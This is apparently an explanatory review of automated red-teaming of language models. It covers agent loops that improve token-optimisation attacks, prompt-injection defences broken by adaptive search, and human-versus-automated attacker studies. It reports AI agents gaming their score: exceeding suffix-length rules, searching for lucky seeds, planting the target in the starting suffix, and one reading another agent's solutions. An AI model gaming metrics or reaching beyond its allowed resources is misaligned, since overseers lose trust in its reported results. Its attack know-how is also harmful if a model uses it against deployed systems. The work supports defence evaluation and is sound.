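Some of the agent's advantage could come from tuning old methods more carefully than their inventors did. To check this, the researchers tuned the 25 best published methods with Optuna, a standard tool that picks new settings based on earlier results. Optuna had 100 trials per method, or 2,500 in all, while the agent had 100 experiments.

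The agent's sixth version had a lower loss on Qwen than anything Optuna found, and by version 82 the loss was more than ten times lower. Optuna can change a method's settings but not its code, and the best settings it found often failed on new targets. For example, tuning one method, ADC, on Qwen lowered its held-out loss there from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89.

The factor of ten applies to the training targets on one model. Across held-out targets on five models, including two that the agent had never worked on, version 82 had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. It did worse than plain GCG on Llama-2-7B (4.49 against 4.15), although the agent had worked on that model and two others. It also did worse than untuned ADC on the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B (1.41 against 0.27). The agent found a better optimiser on average, but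 an evaluator would still want to run several of the older methods beside it.

### Transfer to a prompt-injection defence

A prompt injection is text hidden in material a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, and meant to make the model follow someone else's instructions. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open model trained to obey the user and ignore instructions in such material. The researchers gave it 50 ordinary tasks and tried to make it print a fixed, harmless word instead of doing them.

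The best methods from the random-target task succeeded on all 50, while the best tuned method succeeded on 82%. The first version of the paper reported 56% for the best existing method, so the gap has shrunk from 44 points to 18. The algorithm transferred without any agent adapting it to Meta-SecAlign or to prompt injection, though each attack still had to search for a new suffix using that model's own gradients. In a separate experiment, agents improved on existing attacks against an open model that screens messages for harmful content.

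The attacks that reached 100% choose token numbers directly, and the researchers did not require that the suffix, once written out as text, split back into the same tokens. An attacker who can only plant text in a document might therefore be unable to deliver some of these suffixes. The attacks also only had to make the model print one word, which is a simpler goal than making an agent carry out an action.

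### Four agents compared

The researchers repeated the random-target task with three other models as the agent. The table gives losses on Qwen, with the best published method for comparison.

| Source of the method | Loss on training targets | Loss on held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best published method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
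| The same, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, matched Opus on held-out targets and reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where GPT-5.5's method reached 92%. GLM-5.1's best method was worse than classical tuning with Optuna, so running an agent in a loop does not guarantee a stronger attack.

### Mostly recombination

*Claudini* traces where each improvement came from and finds no fundamentally new algorithm. The agents mainly merged published methods and then adjusted the combined method's settings. Most versions changed only settings.

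Merging methods still lowered the loss greatly. Opus's decisive step was to combine ADC, which searches over blends of tokens, with the gradient rescaling from an improved form of GCG. On held-out targets for Qwen, tuned ADC alone had a loss of 5.24, and the tuned GCG variant with the rescaling had 2.47. An early combination of the two reached 0.63. Kimi independently found the same combination, and its final method differed from one of Opus's best only in three settings and in a different but equivalent way of summing the loss.

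Many other ideas failed. Several of Opus's variants had losses between 8 and 12, far worse than the methods it had started from. The most original additions were ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as replacing a few tokens at random and returning to the best earlier state.

The researchers call their results a lower bound on what such agents can do, and attribute this partly to the design of the loop. Each experiment is a complete attack, whereas a person would inspect a failing run and test half-formed ideas, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

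### The loop without its library

An ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to measure its contribution, shows how much the agents depended on earlier research. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG instead of the full library, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. This corresponds to a probability of about 12% instead of 89% for a typical target token.

Working from GCG alone, the agent reached a loss of 2.12, which is worse than the 1.70 that classical tuning reached with the best published method. An evaluator who had no library and could choose only one approach would therefore have done better to collect and tune the published methods than to let the agent work from GCG alone. The agent still beat the best untuned method, which had a loss of 3.78, so it recovered on its own some of what researchers had added since 2023.

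It is unclear how much of that was invention. Removing the library takes away working code and measured scores, but the agent had probably read about many of the methods during training, and might have done even worse without that knowledge. Alternatively, Opus may have had the right ideas but lacked reliable code to build them from. Either way, most of the gain depended on already published work, as it did for the search tool of Yao and colleagues. Unlike that tool, the agent can add its own methods, but these were much weaker when it started from GCG alone.

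This weakens the case for using such a loop on unusual defences. Seven years of published methods already existed for attacking language models by token search, but there may be none that fit a defence built on a new principle.

### Gaming the score

An agent told to lower an attack's loss may find ways to do so without improving the attack. In the run against the message-screening model, Opus stopped finding real improvements about halfway through its 189 versions. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell from 1.19 to 0.03, but the new versions did no better on held-out examples, which exposed the problem. The agent's published instructions now forbid methods that override the suffix length or the budget.

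GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the target, so its method could place the target in the starting suffix. This trick works for any target, so testing on held-out targets did not expose it, and the method's held-out loss was 0.04, lower than any in the table above. The optimiser was no better, but this became clear only when the method was tried on a different task and fell behind the best tuned method on Meta-SecAlign. The researchers left the method out of the main comparison and told the agent not to pursue the idea. In another run, the same agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same graphics cards, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

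Other studies of automated research have found similar behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants an optional shortcut in each task that raises the public score and ruins the held-out score. The gap between the two scores then measures cheating. That design would catch the seed search but miss GPT-5.5's shortcut. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) explains that held-out data may not be enough, because an agent can often read the evaluation code, or guess how it works, and shape its solution to the metric.

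For someone testing a defence, some of this gaming is harmless. A suffix that breaks the defence within the threat model is a valid counterexample even if the agent found it by trying different random seeds or reusing an old answer. A suffix that exceeds the allowed length is invalid, but a short program can check for that. Wasted effort is a larger problem, because an agent that uses half its experiments to try new seeds tests the defence less thoroughly than you would expect from the number of experiments.

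### A minimum for defence claims

The researchers propose that surviving attacks from such a loop should be a minimum requirement for new defences, and say that robustness claims are "not credible" otherwise.

Most groups that publish defences can afford to run these agents. The agents ran on subscriptions of $20 to $200, with five A100 graphics cards per run. GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments take roughly 32 hours, or at most 160 hours of graphics-card time across the five cards. Attacking a 70-billion-parameter model at the end needs larger hardware.

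Access is a bigger obstacle. The methods need gradients, so only the owner of a proprietary model can run them on it, and outsiders would be unable to check the result. Some defences also work outside the model, for example by restricting what an agent's tools may do. These rules have no gradients, so a loop that rewrites token optimisers leaves them largely unexamined. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents, found such system-level defences the most robust of those it tested.

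The proposal also does not specify which agent or library to use, and both affect the result. On this task, GLM-5.1's best method was a weaker optimiser than plain tuning provides, so a defence that withstood it would have faced a weaker attack than one without an agent. A claim that a defence survived would mean little without details of the agent, the starting methods, the number of experiments and the budget for each attack.

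Five of *Claudini*'s six researchers, with several colleagues, made an early attempt to meet the standard. Their paper, *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presents a defence that learns how much each part of a model's attention mechanism should reduce the influence of untrusted text. They had GPT-5.6 Sol improve the best *Claudini* attack against this defence over 50 rounds, then tested the result on 200 cases. The attack still reached a 50% success rate, but it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model or one trained with the SecAlign method.

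The proposal does not give the threshold that would decide whether the defence survived. On one of the two test sets, the attack broke half the cases within $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which an A100 card running at full speed completes in a little over three minutes. Tripling that small amount of computation would hardly stop an attacker who has the weights. But the same defence held a black-box attack to 10% success, against 97% on the undefended model, so it may help considerably when the attacker cannot compute gradients. Reporting how much computation a break takes, as Shilov and colleagues do, is more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

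A standard of this kind also has to account for attacks that make no progress. *RAISED* (2026), another defence paper, tried a black-box tool that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the tool never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness. *APEX* (2026) tried *AutoDojo*'s attacks, found little improvement over the original ones and left that setting out of its reported stress tests. A white-box loop is less likely to stall, because the loss shows whether one failed suffix came closer to working than another.

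## Automated and human attackers compared on language-model defences

Two studies of prompt injection compare an automated tool with people, and they reach opposite results. In one, people broke all 29 test scenarios and an automated search broke 69% of them. In the other, OpenAI reports that its attack model succeeded 84% of the time and people 13%. OpenAI's tool was probably stronger, and the studies also seem to have counted human success differently.

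### Why language models are harder to test

An automated attack on an image classifier has a gradient to follow, a limit on how much it can change the image, and a label that a program can check. The ICML 2026 paper *Position* explains why attacks on language models often lack all three.

Because text consists of separate tokens, a gradient is only a rough guide to which token to try next, and *Position* describes the resulting search as close to random. The search also tends to optimise for a proxy goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing, which doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is harmful.

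Texts also have no agreed measure of distance. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse, and limiting how much an attacker can change the input would make little sense, because the content is harmful whatever the input was. Researchers therefore let attackers send almost anything, which makes attacks hard to compare and allows some trivial ones. For example, getting a model to repeat a harmful text proves little, because the attacker already had the text.

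Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. Such judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, and attackers can fool them too. A judge may also miss the same harmful answers as the defence. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and a filter blocks the 90 that it recognises as harmful. If the judge recognises only the same 90, it will mark the other ten as harmless, and the defence will appear to stop every attack.

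Prompt injections against agents avoid part of this problem, because a program can check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Both comparisons between people and tools use tasks of this kind, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks.

### Twelve defences and three kinds of automated attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each. The automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or search. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

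| Type of defence | Defences | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate model that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71–94% |
| A check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON, every case for Data Sentinel |

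Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Meta-SecAlign, for instance, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while an attacker plants text in the material it reads. AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks. The adaptive search raised the success rate to 96%.

Knowledge of the defence helped the search. It succeeded against MELON on one model 76% of the time without a description of the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it MELON's paper and code. The reinforcement-learning attacker found ways to raise its score against StruQ without defeating it, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

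The search did worst on GPT-5 Mini, as its results on two of the four models show.

| Defence | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% |

AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so anyone who tested only with that attack could have concluded that any of these defences worked perfectly. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

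The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The researchers believe several independent runs per scenario would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, though they did not test this.

### People against the search

The researchers held an online competition for human attackers, with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that the agent would encounter during its task, then watched its reasoning and actions as it ran. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A program decided whether each attack had worked, and human judges handled appeals. Shorter successful attacks scored more points, which encouraged participants to keep refining them.

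Human participants broke every scenario, each of which combined a task, a model and usually a defence. The automated search had been run on 29 of these scenarios and broke 69% of them, so people succeeded on roughly nine where it failed. As a group, people also needed fewer queries.

However, this comparison gives people a large advantage. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run. Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, so even these figures are rough.

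Most individual submissions failed. Across 30 pairings of a defence and a model, the success rate was below 10% in 23 and reached at most 43.7%. For GPT-5 behind the Protect AI detector, it was 0.0% at both settings tested, even though participants broke every challenge. Rounding may explain this, or the rates may follow the contest's stricter rule, which also required the agent to finish the user's own task.

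### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

A low success rate per attempt is compatible with breaking nearly everything. If each attempt works with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and copy what works, but the success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success still differ widely in practice.

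*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, which the company Gray Swan held in late 2025 with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes. The participants attacked 13 models that were using tools, writing code or operating a computer. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a stated harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to avoid revealing this. A program usually checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

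Participants made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. On Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, 0.5% of attempts worked, but people broke 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts worked and people broke all 37. The number of successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so every model still had weaknesses at the end.

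Averages also hide differences in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of these groups each came from a single person. The largest group worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An evaluator who wants to know what skilled attackers can do would learn more from those few people than from the average participant.

Counting a scenario as broken after one success has the opposite fault, because an attack may succeed once by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models those attacks had broken, many failed the second time.

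### GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* relied on an existing language model that nobody had trained for the job. OpenAI's GPT-Red is a language model trained specifically to attack others. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe its training as self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

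1. The system picks a task, a defending model, a place where an outsider could plant text, and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing data.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that change something a real outsider could not control.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. Both then update.

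In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders pushed it to look for each one's particular weakness. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Few groups outside the largest companies could afford this.

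To compare automated and human attackers, OpenAI rebuilt Gray Swan's late-2025 contest internally, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The human attackers were therefore contest participants with a wide range of skill, not professionals assembled by OpenAI. The announcement *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the automated attacker succeeded "on 84% of scenarios compared to 13% for humans". Neither the announcement nor the paper gives the time or number of attempts behind these figures, or states who judged the attacks.

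It is also unclear what the 13% measures. If it is the share of scenarios that people broke on GPT-5.1, it conflicts with the contest's own results, in which the lowest share for any model was 35%, on Claude Opus 4.5. The 13% can't be the contest's success rate per attempt either, because that was at most 8.5% for any model.

Two other explanations fit better. The human figure could be the success rate per judged submission, which was 12.8% across all models, or OpenAI may have rerun existing human attacks on GPT-5.1 and averaged the results. Wallace and colleagues describe the figures as average success rates, and say they removed the human-written attack from each test and had GPT-Red write a new one. If OpenAI reran old attacks, people may have written many of them for other models, whereas GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.1.

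On either explanation, 13% is an average over single attacks by people of very mixed skill. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the search broke 69% of the scenarios, while typical submissions by people worked less than 10% of the time, so people would also have lost there by that kind of measure. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they appear to from the headline figures. People also had less opportunity to break GPT-5.1 than the contest's other models, because it was included only in the second of the two main waves and received fewer attempts.

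Wallace and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. Access to the target therefore accounts for part of GPT-Red's advantage over people, and training for the rest. Contest participants could test their attacks too, but OpenAI does not report how much testing each side did.

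In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human attackers, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. In this test, other people had already chosen the task to attack, where to plant the text and what the attack should achieve, which is a large part of the work of examining a new defence.

### Whether the tools find anything new

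An earlier OpenAI post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, observed that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly reports that its search tried many strategies, but none that seemed completely new.

OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack that succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say the tool found it independently, at about the same time as other researchers. But participants in the Gray Swan contest were already using a strategy with the same name in late 2025, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red seems to have found an effective idea without being told about it, but people had found it too.

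Two other tests suggest that GPT-Red can handle unfamiliar systems, though neither included human attackers. In the first, it attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In the second, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

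According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red has had less training on attacks hidden in images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks. A good result against GPT-Red is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works against these kinds of attack.

### A 0.05% failure rate

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, and then had GPT-Red attack that model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. In the rebuilt contest, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time with indirect injections, which are planted in material the agent reads.

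These rates show that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red, but not that it resists every attacker. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and an attacker can find six of them. Training on that attacker's examples may fix all six. The attacker's success rate then falls to zero, although the other four weaknesses remain. Designers can fit an image defence to AutoAttack in much the same way, and the developers of GPT-5.6 deliberately fitted it to GPT-Red.

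GPT-Red was also at a disadvantage in this test. OpenAI trained it against models up to GPT-5.5, then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could still test and revise individual attacks on GPT-5.6, but OpenAI does not report training it further against that model. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and measure the success rate again.

GPT-5.6 resisted a smaller share of less familiar attacks in OpenAI's own tests. Wallace and colleagues kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, several datasets and the whole area of agentic coding out of the model's training. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these held-out tests. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because scoring errors sometimes make a perfect result impossible. But GPT-Red also generated these attacks, so the tests measure how well GPT-5.6 resists attacks in new examples and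 settings, not attacks from a different attacker.

GPT-5.6 also resisted all but one of a set of attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest, and OpenAI considers that one wrongly scored. This is encouraging, but the attacks are fixed and predate the model. Meta-SecAlign did nearly as well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks before the adaptive search broke it.

Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can try many times. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. However, OpenAI tested the model without the other safeguards it uses in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

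### What a fair comparison would need

The table sets out the main differences between the two comparisons.

| | *The Attacker Moves Second* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | several models, most with an added defence | GPT-5.1 |
| People | participants in the study's own contest | participants in an earlier public contest |
| Automated attacker | one search per scenario, up to 800 queries | a trained model that could test its attacks, number of attempts not stated |
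| Human success | any participant breaks the scenario | probably an average over attacks |
| Judge | a program, with people deciding appeals | not stated |
| Result for people | 100% | 13% |
| Result for the tool | 69% | 84% |

A better study would give human and automated attackers the same scenarios, the same version of the target and the same information about the defence. It would report success per attempt and per scenario for each group, along with the results of the best individuals. If 300 people try a scenario, the tool should get many independent runs as well. The judges should not know whether a person or a program wrote each attack.

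Budgets for human and automated attackers are hard to match. A tool can make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to make a few, so allowing both the same number of attempts would favour people, while allowing the same time would favour the tool. Equal spending may be fairer, but evaluators would have to decide how much of GPT-Red's training cost to include. That cost is very large for a single test, though OpenAI can spread it over every model GPT-Red attacks.

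Neither study measures how well people do when they use automated tools, although security specialists already work this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends using human attacks alongside automated ones.

An outside group should also run the comparison, because GPT-Red's figures come from OpenAI, which was testing its own attack tool on models it sells. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse. The two sets of results are also not fully independent, since Milad Nasr is an author of both *The Attacker Moves Second* and the GPT-Red paper, and OpenAI staff helped with the paper on the Gray Swan contest.

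Gray Swan's contest could provide much of what is missing. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026. It then opened a three-week public challenge in which people attack production agents for large prizes. If developers entered their automated attackers under the same rules, people and tools would face the same agents in the same weeks, and neither side's developer would do the scoring.
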